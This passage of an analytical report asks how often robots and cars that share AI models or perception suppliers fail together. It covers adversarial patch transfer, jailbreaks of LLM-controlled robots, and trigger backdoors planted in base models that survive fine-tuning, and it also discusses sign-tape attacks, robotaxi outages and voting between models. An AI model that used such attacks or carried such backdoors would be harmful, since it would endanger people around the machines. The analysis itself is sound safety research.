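Pang and colleagues also show why these experiments need a control. A plain grey square, placed at random, lowered OpenVLA's average success from 69 to 48 per cent. Random noise lowered UniVLA's from 93 to 68 per cent. The squares probably sometimes hid something the robot needed to see, which would cause failures in any model.

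A patch may transfer poorly because the attack is weak. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a patch on one world action model, FastWAM, and tried it on another, LaWAM. The patch cut LaWAM's average success from 99 to 37 per cent. Success was 81 per cent with a patch made using Lu and colleagues' method, and 92 per cent with a random pattern. A better patch might also do more damage to π0, so π0's small drop doesn't rule out a weakness shared with OpenVLA.

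Making a second robot fail is much easier than making it do one particular wrong thing. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes patches designed to make a robot carry out a different task from the one in its instruction. When patches built on one variant of the InstructVLA model were tried on another, they succeeded in at most 12 per cent of attempts. The same patch may therefore make two related robots fail in different ways.

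### Instructions that make a robot accept a harmful command

A jailbreak is an instruction worded so that a model accepts a command it should refuse. Published results are mixed on whether the same wording works on very different robots.

In 2025, Robey and colleagues presented RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), it succeeded in every test on three systems: a language model for self-driving cars, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o for planning, and a four-legged Unitree robot that used GPT-3.5. RoboPAIR adapts its instructions to each target, so these results show that all three systems were vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but not that any one instruction worked on all of them.

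Differences between robots' software give some protection. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) explains that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plan contains logical errors or calls functions the robot doesn't have. This protection is unreliable, since an attacker can check whether a robot is able to carry out the plan.

*JailWAM* (2026) tests transfer more directly, by taking instructions found using one world action model, LingBot-VA, and giving them unchanged to another, Cosmos Policy. Human judges rated 46.5 per cent of the resulting simulated runs as successful attacks. This is close to the rate for ordinary language models. The most transferable jailbreak in *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, succeeded on other models about 43 per cent of the time on average. The two figures come from different tests, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

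### Faults that survive a robot maker's fine-tuning

Someone who tampers with a base model before its release could affect every brand that builds on it, if the fault survives each maker's fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inject Once Survive Later* by planting faults in three base models, OpenVLA, π0.5 and SpatialVLA. A robot running one of these models works normally until a particular everyday object, the trigger, comes into view. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean recordings, as an unsuspecting robot maker would.

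Their score measures how far success falls when the trigger is present, with a deduction if the model also becomes worse without it:

score = (1 − success with trigger / normal model's success with trigger) × (success without trigger / normal model's success without trigger)

On LIBERO's Goal suite, for example, the tampered OpenVLA succeeded 94 per cent of the time without the trigger and 5 per cent with it. A normal model succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time with or without the trigger. These results give a score of about 93 per cent.

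After fine-tuning, the faults planted in OpenVLA had average scores of 95.3 per cent on LIBERO and 79.8 per cent on a real Franka arm. An earlier method, BadVLA, scored 31.7 and 36.6 per cent. Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss the new faults, because the tampered model succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time without the trigger, compared with 96.4 per cent for a normal model.

The faults can persist after fine-tuning because it changes some parts of a model far more than others. Zhou and colleagues found that the vision encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most sensitive to fine-tuning, such as the action head. The clean recordings also contain no examples that would correct the robot's behaviour when the trigger appears.

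An accidental blind spot could survive for the same reasons. But the team designed its faults to last, so the older methods, which scored between 8 and 32 per cent on LIBERO, may be a better guide to accidental ones. The team also used one group of LIBERO tasks to plant the faults and other LIBERO tasks to fine-tune OpenVLA, so the two sets of simulated data were fairly similar. A maker whose recordings differ more from the base model's data might overwrite more of the fault.

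### From deliberate attacks to accidents

Attackers search for weaknesses that models share, so a successful transfer shows that such a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary scenes trigger it. Random patterns rarely have the effect of a designed patch. In Lu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA still succeeded 72 per cent of the time with random noise in view, compared with 0.5 per cent with the patch.

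If one scene in a million happens to contain a pattern that makes two related robots fail, that pattern would add at most one joint failure per million scenes. In the earlier example with clear glass, two robots with separately developed models failed together 2,500 times per million scenes because the same scenes were hard for both. A dramatic attack can therefore reveal a weakness that causes very few accidents.

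Some weaknesses have ordinary triggers. In Fu and colleagues' tests, a plain picture of a robot arm raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 26 to 50 per cent. A robot might see something similar on a poster, or when it works beside another arm. But the same picture raised UniVLA's failure rate only from 5 to 10 per cent, although a designed patch transferred well between the two models. Attack results can therefore greatly overstate how often two models would fail together on something they encounter by chance.

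Failure rates in these tests are also weak evidence about injuries. In LIBERO, a failure means that the robot didn't finish its task. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can have very different consequences in different physical situations.

Poor transfer doesn't guarantee that models' errors are independent either. Patches mostly test how models react to strange patterns, and a model that ignores them can still overlook clear glass or misinterpret an instruction. OpenVLA and π0 could share these weaknesses even though a patch made on one barely affects the other.

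Attack results can help testers decide which robots to compare first. If a patch transfers strongly between two models, the models probably process images in similar ways, and their ordinary failures are more likely to overlap. On this evidence, a tester with a limited budget should compare OpenVLA with UniVLA before π0.

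## Driver assistance in cars: many brands, few perception suppliers

Cars provide a longer record than robots of many brands using the same perception system. A driver-assistance system monitors the road, usually through a camera behind the windscreen, and warns the driver, brakes or steers. Many carmakers buy the part that interprets the camera image from Mobileye, an Israeli company that Intel controls. Mobileye sells its EyeQ chips with its own software for recognising vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and signs.

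### How many cars share Mobileye's perception

By 27 December 2025, more than 230 million vehicles had been fitted with an EyeQ chip, according to Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators. That total includes the earliest cars, so some have presumably been scrapped. The company was working with more than 50 carmakers, and it shipped about 35.7 million systems in 2025, up from 29.0 million in 2024. At that rate, Mobileye ships as many systems in about six hours as IDC counted humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. But cars from just four carmakers brought in 51 per cent of its revenue, and cars from eight brought in 82 per cent.

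Estimates of market share depend on which chips they include. Yole Group's *AI Drives the Wheel* (2025) gives Mobileye 36 per cent of the driver-assistance market. Yole Group's *Automotive Computing and AI 2026* (2026) still ranks Mobileye first in standalone driver-assistance processors. NVIDIA has more than 60 per cent of the market for central processors, which take over work that separate units used to do. Counterpoint Research's *Global Shifts in ADAS and Autonomous Vehicles*, from the first half of 2025, forecast that five suppliers (Mobileye, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Horizon Robotics and Huawei) would have a combined share of 69 per cent in 2025.

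These figures are shares of chips, which are a poor measure of shared perception. A carmaker can run its own software on an NVIDIA chip, so two brands that use NVIDIA chips may interpret images in completely different ways. The same is true of robot makers that share only a chip supplier. EyeQ is a better sign of a shared weakness because it normally comes with Mobileye's perception software. But the 230 million vehicles don't all run the same model, because Mobileye has developed six generations of the chip and changed the software along with them.

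Some of the cars also share a map. Mobileye estimates that over 8 million vehicles of various brands send it data about the roads they drive on. The company turns the data into a detailed map, which cars with the more advanced systems use alongside their cameras. A wrong entry in the map could mislead cars of several brands at the same bend, even if their cameras differ.

### Carmakers that built their own

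Tesla replaced Mobileye's system with its own, in 2017 according to Mobileye and in 2016 according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. In 2021, the Chinese brand Zeekr became the first to sell cars with SuperVision, Mobileye's most advanced driver-assistance product. Three years later, it decided to use its own system in much of its 001 model's production. Mercedes-Benz also develops its own system, while NIO, Volvo Cars and Xpeng are developing parts of the software themselves.

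Several Chinese carmakers, including BYD, NIO, XPeng and Li Auto, are designing their own chips. Yole Group attributes this to the cost of changing supplier once a carmaker has designed its cars around one chip. Designing a chip is also expensive, and Yole Group estimates that it becomes a real advantage at around 3 million units in total. Many carmakers therefore develop their chips with a partner such as Socionext, Alchip or Horizon, so a carmaker's own-brand chip may still share parts of its design with chips in other brands' cars.

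Mobileye has kept growing despite these departures. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, it won repeat orders for its basic system from all ten of its largest customers and added two carmakers. Globes' *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026) reports that EyeQ shipments rose 11 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, while world car production fell by about 1 per cent.

### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

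In 2020, the computer-security company McAfee published a test that exposed an error in an early EyeQ chip, the EyeQ3. Its researchers had designed stickers that made their own image classifier misread traffic signs. They put stickers on a 35 mph sign, and two 2016 Teslas with the chip, a Model S and a Model X, misread it almost immediately.

The researchers removed stickers until only a strip of black tape about five centimetres long was left. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the camera read the sign as 85 mph. One of the cars, whose cruise control could take its speed from road signs, began to accelerate. The driver braked well before it reached 85. The altered sign seemed to have this effect only with the first version of that cruise control, and only when the driver switched it on by tapping the lever twice.

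This result is more worrying than most of the patch attacks on robot models because the tape didn't need a specially computed pattern. Dirt or vandalism could plausibly alter a sign in a similar way. But the test doesn't show directly that several brands shared the error, since McAfee tested EyeQ3 only in Teslas. Other cars with the same chip and software would probably have read 85 as well, but their response would have depended on the carmaker. A car that only displays the speed limit would have shown the wrong number and stayed at the speed its driver had chosen.

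McAfee told both companies about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to correct the cars already on the road. Mobileye replied that newer versions of its camera could handle such signs. McAfee then tested a 2020 car with the latest version and could not fool it, but described this testing as very limited. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* reports that the later tests were also on Teslas. This is probably a mistake, because McAfee doesn't name the make and notes that the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye.

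Mobileye explains in its filing that carmakers generally don't replace complex technology until they redesign a model. Better cameras in new cars also don't improve the cars already sold, so a weakness in one chip generation can remain on the road for as long as those cars do.

### Phantoms that fooled two unrelated systems

Also in 2020, security researchers tested driver-assistance systems with phantoms, which are flat images of objects, such as a pedestrian projected onto the road. They used a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, a unit that owners can add to an existing car. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye unit gave the driver false notifications.

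By then Tesla had its own perception system, so a shared supplier can't explain why both were fooled. More likely, any system that depends heavily on cameras has trouble telling a flat picture of a pedestrian from a real one. Eckhardt and Lee predicted the same pattern for separately written programs. Switching from a Mobileye car to a Tesla would not have protected a driver from this weakness.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) extended the idea to print. It starts with two errors that occurred without an attacker, in which a Tesla identified a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light. The researchers found similar behaviour in a Mobileye 630 PRO, which did not use a sign's colour or surroundings. They then hid a traffic sign in a printed advertisement, and the Mobileye camera classified it as real.

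So this kind of unit could still be fooled two years after the first phantom tests. Neither experiment shows whether the cameras built into new cars have the same weakness. Add-on units are also being phased out, and Mobileye describes those it still sells as remaining inventory.

### What recall records can and can't reveal

Recalls by several brands over the same fault in one supplier's perception system would be much stronger evidence than any test with tape or projectors. Mobileye's filing doesn't show whether this has happened. The company acknowledges that its products have had defects, some of which were found only after customers had started using them. It also says its technology has been involved in accidents that killed or injured people, though this doesn't mean the technology caused them. It discusses recalls as a risk but gives no dates, brands or vehicle counts.

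A fault shared by several car brands would be hard to find in the official records. In the United States, makers of cars and car equipment have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but each carmaker recalls its own cars, and two carmakers may describe the same fault in different words and months apart. To connect the notices, a researcher would need to know the supplier, chip generation and software version behind each one.

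A shared fault may also be too small for any one carmaker to notice. Suppose eight brands each have about 100 crashes a year of a certain kind, and a blind spot in their common camera adds 15 to each. A brand's count will often fall anywhere from 90 to 110 by chance, so 115 would hardly stand out. Together the eight brands would have 920 crashes instead of 800, an excess more than four times the usual chance variation. Only someone who compared brands by supplier would see it. Jayaraj's technicians are in the same position, because each looks for a slipped fixture at their own site.

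Many errors never reach a crash record because the driver corrects them. Others can be mistaken for simple driver inattention, as when the camera and the driver both miss a pedestrian. Companies may also have no plans to fix existing cars even after a weakness becomes public, as happened with the tape test. A lack of supplier-wide recalls would therefore be weak evidence that supplier-wide errors are rare.

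### Why the same camera can earn different safety ratings

Safety organisations such as Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States test whether cars brake for obstacles in time. The tests score the whole car and not just its camera, so different scores for brands that buy from the same supplier do not show that their errors are independent.

The distance a car needs to stop is

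distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between detection and braking, and a is how hard it brakes. In the following example, two brands have the same camera and travel at 50 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian. Brand B waits longer, perhaps to give the driver a warning first, and brakes more gently.

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.3 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
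| Braking | 9 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Distance needed to stop | 15 metres | 33 metres |
| Camera detects the pedestrian 30 metres away | stops in time | hits at about 21 km/h |
| Camera never detects the pedestrian | hits at 50 km/h | hits at 50 km/h |

Brand A would score better, yet both cars fail completely in the last row. Cars with different ratings can therefore have the same blind spot. Equal ratings wouldn't prove much either, because two unrelated cameras can both pass a test that includes only situations they handle well.

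Carmakers control much of what happens after detection. Mobileye's newer chips come with a software platform that lets carmakers decide how the car responds to traffic lights and other vehicles, when it gives way, and how its behaviour changes with the weather, road type or country. Mobileye says that sensing, perception and the core driving rules stay the same. Carmakers also choose many of the sensors. One Mobileye system accepts up to six cameras and five radars from other companies, while the basic version relies on a single front camera. Two brands with the same chip can therefore differ in perception if only one adds a radar, which might detect a pedestrian that the camera misses.

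Safety tests may make brands more alike. Mobileye designed its basic system to meet regulations and safety ratings, and according to its filing, the Australian, Japanese and Korean rating programmes have aligned their policies with Euro NCAP's. Suppliers and carmakers in much of the world therefore design for the same test situations. Robot developers who all report scores on LIBERO have a similar incentive to design for the same tasks.

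### How far the comparison with robots goes

A carmaker that buys EyeQ largely can't change its perception software, while a robot maker that adopts GR00T or a π model can retrain it, which may remove some of the inherited weaknesses. Two car brands with the same chip, software and camera position should therefore make the same perception errors more often than two robot brands with the same base model. The difference shrinks if the robot makers freeze the vision encoder or fine-tune only lightly.

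A driver-assistance system also has a much narrower job than a household robot. The basic system has to recognise a limited set of things, including vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and lane markings, and Mobileye has collected tens of millions of video clips for this purpose over decades. After a new customer chooses Mobileye's product, fitting it into the customer's cars takes one to three years. A household robot may have to handle any object and any request, so it will probably have more blind spots, and its maker will have less chance of finding them before the robot goes on sale.

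The biggest difference is that a person remains responsible for driving a car with basic driver assistance, and an attentive driver can still brake if the camera misses a pedestrian. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, 100 unsupervised robots that made such errors equally often would have as many accidents as 10,000 cars. Force limits and collision detection would prevent only some of the robots' accidents.

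Drivers are less able to correct for a false alarm. When the Tesla braked for a projected image of a pedestrian, the driver could react only after the car had started braking. Such errors are closer to those of a robot working alone, which has also already moved by the time a person can intervene. Robot makers might therefore learn more from records of sudden braking for no reason, sorted by supplier, than from records of missed pedestrians.

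Given these differences, robot brands that share a supplier probably make the same error less often than car brands that do, but their errors are probably more likely to cause harm. A low accident rate for driver assistance would therefore be little reassurance about robots.

Driverless vehicles would make a closer comparison. Volkswagen, Schaeffler, Verne and Holon have all agreed to develop vehicles for Mobileye's self-driving system, so one system could drive several brands with nobody at the wheel. In October 2026, Globes quoted Mobileye's chief executive as calling performance without a driver "a critical milestone" that still lay ahead. Mobileye also became a robot maker in February 2026, when it bought Mentee, the humanoid company that NVIDIA lists among the users of its simulation tools. Mobileye intends to combine Mentee's robots with its own AI technology. If that includes the vision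 software from its cars, the robots could miss some of the same things the cars do.

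## How coinciding errors change the worst case

If n robots each fail with probability p, they average np failures whether they fail separately or together. Correlation changes only how far the number can stray from that average:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two robots. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* gives the same formula in a slightly different form. When ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is the same as for independent failures. In a fleet of 10,000, a correlation of 0.001 makes the variance eleven times as large, even though it is too weak to notice by comparing two robots.

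### Three fleets that average one failure a day

Suppose 10,000 robots each fail with probability 0.0001 a day, so the fleet averages one failure a day. If the failures are independent, ten or more would happen on the same day about once in 25,000 years.

In a second fleet, a tenth of each robot's risk comes from a trigger that makes every robot fail at once. The trigger has a 0.00001 probability of occurring each day, and each robot's separate risk falls to 0.00009, so the fleet still averages one failure a day. But the chance of ten or more failures in a day is now about one in 100,000, and when the trigger occurs, all 10,000 robots fail. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes the same structure, called a common shock, for financial losses.

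A third fleet has the same average and correlation as the second, but all its failures come from a trigger that occurs about once in 1,000 days and makes a random tenth of the robots fail.

| Fleet | Average failures a day | ρ | Chance of ten or more in a day | Failures on such a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 | 0 | 1 in 10 million | usually 10 |
| A tenth of the risk from a trigger that hits every robot | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
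| All the risk from a trigger that hits one robot in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |

So even knowing the correlation ρ exactly isn't enough to work out how bad the worst day could be. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), a paper on borrowers who default together, explains that the extreme tail depends on how the shared cause varies.

A good safety record would also be weak evidence about the worst case. The second fleet has a 96 per cent chance of going ten years without encountering its trigger, and until the trigger occurs, it would look slightly safer than the first.

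The average harm stays the same only if a failure does equal damage whether it happens alone or alongside others. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models an exception, in which farms that follow the same faulty advice over-fertilise together and the cost grows with the square of their combined error. If harm from robots grew with the square of the daily number of failures, the average harm would be the variance of that number plus the square of its mean. That is about 2 for the independent fleet and about 1,000 for each of the other two.

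### Accidents one after another

Most blind spots cause errors only when a robot meets a particular local scene, so the resulting accidents are scattered over weeks or months. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis, recalled its software in December 2025 because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. A car can make this mistake only where a school bus has stopped, so the fault doesn't make the whole fleet fail at once.

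The harm from such a blind spot depends on how soon someone connects the accidents. Waymo can search the records of its whole fleet, but robot makers that share a provider may each see only their own records. The table shows how many accidents happen before engineers find every brand's blind spot, assuming that eight brands each have one accident of the same kind every six months and that engineers recognise a pattern after three.

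| | Each brand studies only its own accidents | Brands pool their reports |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unrelated models, each with its own blind spot | 24 | 24 |
| One shared model with one blind spot | 24 | 3 |

A brand that relies only on its own reports sees its third accident after 18 months. If the brands share a model and pool their reports, they see the third after little more than two months. Sharing a model can therefore reduce total harm, provided that the brands pool their reports and the provider can correct all their robots. In this example, pooling doesn't help brands that use unrelated models, because each model has a different fault.

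### What could make many robots fail together

Robots that share a weakness fail simultaneously only if something triggers it in many of them at once. The best-documented case is the power cut that hit about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. But so many requested confirmation at once that the answers came late, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on.

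At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police blamed a "system failure", and the cause was still under investigation the next day, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

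Weather and holidays can also make errors coincide. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that traffic immobilised some Waymo cars on 4 July 2026. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco, and at least two of the company's cars got into difficulty. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before it paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

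These events show that one trigger can disable many machines at once. But each involved a single company's fleet, and most of the cars stopped instead of doing something dangerous, so the events aren't examples of several brands making the same wrong movement because they share a model.

For robots with shared foundation models, the possible triggers remain conjecture:

- **A faulty model update** could reach several brands overnight. If it damaged only the handling of glass mugs, the accidents would still come one by one. To make robots fail together, it would have to spoil something they do all the time, such as walking or gripping.
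- **A new product** could appear on thousands of shelves in one week. Robots would encounter it at different times of day, which might leave hours or days to warn their owners.
- **A season** could bring low winter sun or wet floors to a whole region. Makers can prepare for this if they have tested their robots in such conditions.
- **A circulated instruction**, perhaps from a popular video, could prompt many owners to give their robots the same bad command on the same evening. Jailbreaks do sometimes transfer between robot models in simulation, but there seems to be no record of such an event.

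Financial markets are much more exposed to simultaneous failure than robots in separate kitchens, because traders all respond to the same prices and each trade changes the price for everyone else. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied markets with traders based on language models. When these traders received misleading information, tracking error was five to seven times as high as in a market without them. The paper concludes that adding models from more providers wouldn't remove the main cause. It also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs with similar rules briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value. Because robots in separate kitchens aren't linked the way traders are, the size of the effect in markets is weak evidence about robots.

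### What limits the harm

Even if all 10,000 robots in the second fleet failed at once, most of the failures would probably hurt nobody. A rough estimate is

injuries = robots that fail × share with a person in reach × chance that such a failure injures

If one robot in 20 has somebody within reach and one in 50 of those failures causes an injury, there are ten injuries. A fault at night, when most of the robots were charging, would cause fewer.

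Lower speeds reduce the last factor. A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. But speed limits don't prevent an arm from moving gently to the wrong place.

A provider can also limit how many robots fail. If it sends an update to 1 per cent of the fleet and waits a day before continuing, a fault that appears immediately can affect at most 100 of the 10,000 robots.

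Emergency services set a different limit, because they can help only so many people at once. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 cars by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to a text message from the city's mayor to Waymo's chief executive, quoted in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

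The city's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the company's emergency line, mostly on hold (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. That may well be right, but the stranded cars gave the city more to deal with when it had the least capacity to spare.

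How long cars wait for an answer depends heavily on when their questions arrive. If 800 cars each send a question at the same moment and ten operators each take a minute per answer, the last car waits 80 minutes. If the same questions arrive evenly over a day, hardly any car has to wait.

Stopped machines can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published a comment on the power cut noting that some robotaxis blocked others, so operators might have had to move them in a particular order. Perlo and colleagues imagine a group of robots getting jammed together and running people over while trying to get free. No such accident seems to have happened, but robots of several brands already share warehouses and could plausibly block one another. In such cases, ten failures at once do more harm than ten separate ones, so correlation raises the average harm as well as its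 spread.

### Can sameness hurt on an ordinary day?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately than either firm does.

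Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise, while a shared algorithm's ranking is correct 53 per cent of the time and random otherwise. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet the two people hired are worth an average total of 2.53 if both firms use the algorithm and 2.54 if both use their own rankings. With the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the second name on the same list, which may be wrong, whereas a separate ranking would give it another chance to find the best candidate if the first firm missed them.

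Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists for any level of accuracy in the firms' own rankings if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. In the example, the trap disappears once the algorithm is correct more than about 54 per cent of the time.

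This mechanism mostly doesn't apply to robots. The loss arises because one firm's choice removes a candidate from the other's list, whereas a robot that picks up a mug in one home takes nothing away from a robot in another. This result therefore gives no reason to expect a shared robot model to perform worse on an ordinary day. The exception is when one robot takes over a task that another couldn't finish, because a second attempt is more useful if it doesn't repeat the first robot's mistake.

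The same conflict of incentives applies to robot makers. A maker has good reason to pick the most reliable model on the market, but it doesn't bear the harm when ambulances arrive late because other brands' robots failed in the same hour as its own. The fertiliser study likewise distinguishes a farm's own risk from the risk to everyone.

### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since co-written *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which examines objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring, and concludes that it is less harmful than critics suppose. Only some of the paper's reasoning applies to physical injury.

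The best-known objection to firms sharing an algorithm is that a person rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the firms use. This reply fails for robots because the number of people they can injure isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people where opportunities aren't exclusive, as with film awards, and they leave medicine to future work.

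Shared blind spots can put fewer people at risk than independent ones. Suppose each of two brands is unsafe around 10 people in 100, perhaps because its model wrongly predicts how they move with a wheelchair or a walking frame. If the brands share the blind spot, the same 10 people are at risk from both. If their blind spots are independent, 19 people are at risk on average, 1 from both brands and 18 from just one. Those 18 could buy the other brand. But people who meet a robot in a shop or hospital can't choose its maker, and for them the total risk is the same whether or not the blind spots are shared.

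A second objection is that a single algorithm gives people one target to manipulate. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants can also target one firm's algorithm when there are many. Sharing a model makes more difference to someone who wants robots to cause damage than to a job applicant, who needs only one job. An attack on a shared model may reach several brands, whereas an attack on one of many unrelated models reaches only one. Further training of the shared model often weakens the attack.

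Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a third objection, that people who all follow one algorithm may stop exploring alternatives. They simulated 1,000 people who choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, always picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option for good. When the simulated people were split into groups with separate records, they identified the better option more often.

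Hiring partly avoids this problem because firms can't all employ the same person, so some must try candidates lower on the list. Robot makers lack this protection because they can all use the same grip for a glass. If that grip is slightly worse than one nobody tries, the weakness could last for years in every brand. Hedden and Raghavan add that even a little randomness or variety among users can restore enough exploration. Robot makers probably supply some of that variety because their robots' bodies and their customers differ.

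### When the shared model is simply safer

These comparisons hold the failure rate constant, but robot makers may adopt a shared model because it fails less often. A large provider can learn from more robots than any one maker can, and a single correction can help every brand that uses the model.

Imagine that separate models would cause one failure a day across the 10,000 robots, while a shared model would cause half as many. Even if a tenth of the shared model's failures came from a trigger that hits every robot, the fleet would average 0.45 isolated failures a day and 0.05 in mass events. Let k be the harm of a failure in a mass event compared with an isolated one. The shared model does less harm on average if

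0.45 + 0.05k < 1

which is true whenever k is below 11. A society that especially fears disasters might still prefer separate models at a lower k, but it would be accepting more injuries in exchange for a smaller worst day.

Cities face this choice with robotaxis. Human drivers make mistakes largely independently, and a fleet of robotaxis replaces some of them with one system. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's own data show its cars causing far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. It also describes a CNN investigation that found new problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars could still be the safer choice after a day like 20 December, as long as such days remain rare and fire engines can get through.

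## Running different models side by side and letting them check each other

A fleet owner can buy robots that run different models, which limits how many fail together. A robot maker can put several models into one robot and let them vote on or veto its actions, which lowers that robot's failure rate.

In the earlier example, one trigger makes all 10,000 robots in a fleet fail at once. If four unrelated models each run a quarter of the fleet, and each has its own trigger, roughly 2,500 robots fail on the worst day instead of 10,000. Such days come four times as often, so the average number of failures stays the same.

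If every robot instead runs the same three models and follows the majority, each robot fails less often, because two models have to be wrong before the majority is. But if two of the models misread a scene, they misread it in all 10,000 robots, so the fleet is as uniform as before. Both remedies work only to the extent that the models make different errors.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

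John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

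Voting still cut the error rate by a factor of 19 compared with a single program. Across all possible groups of three programs, the majority was wrong on an average of about 37 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one in a million.

Some of the students had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same unusual inputs. The students shared no code, whereas robot models often share an encoder or recordings, so a vote among robot models may well gain less than 19-fold.

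### Neural networks that learn from the same pictures

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran a similar test with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Two had a simple, fully connected design, and three had a convolutional design, which suits images better. Networks of the same design differed only in numerical precision. The researchers trained all five on the same 60,000 pictures and tested them on 10,000 others. The table shows three pairs of these networks. The first three columns of figures follow from the published error rates.

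| Pair | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | κ | Same wrong answer | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple networks | 1.26% | 0.024% | 0.81 | 1.12% | 0.73% |
| Two convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.002% | 0.53 | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| One of each | 0.25% | 0.007% | 0.24 | 0.19% | 1.58% |

Mixing the designs made the errors less alike, as the lower κ shows. But it hardly reduced the number of mistakes a check would miss, because the simple network was about four times as likely to be wrong as its partner. The mixed pair also disagreed more than three times as often as the two convolutional networks. A robot maker who adds a weaker model for variety could get many more interruptions and little extra safety.

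When the networks failed together, they usually gave the same wrong answer. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about teams of language-model agents, warns that this kind of shared failure can look like corroboration. In the digit results, the better network in the mixed pair is wrong 0.42 per cent of the time, and when the two networks agree, they are wrong 0.19 per cent of the time. Agreement therefore roughly halves the risk of error, whereas with independent errors it would have cut the risk to less than 0.01 per cent.

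Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. This is difficult for a robot because it would first have to recognise that a situation is new.

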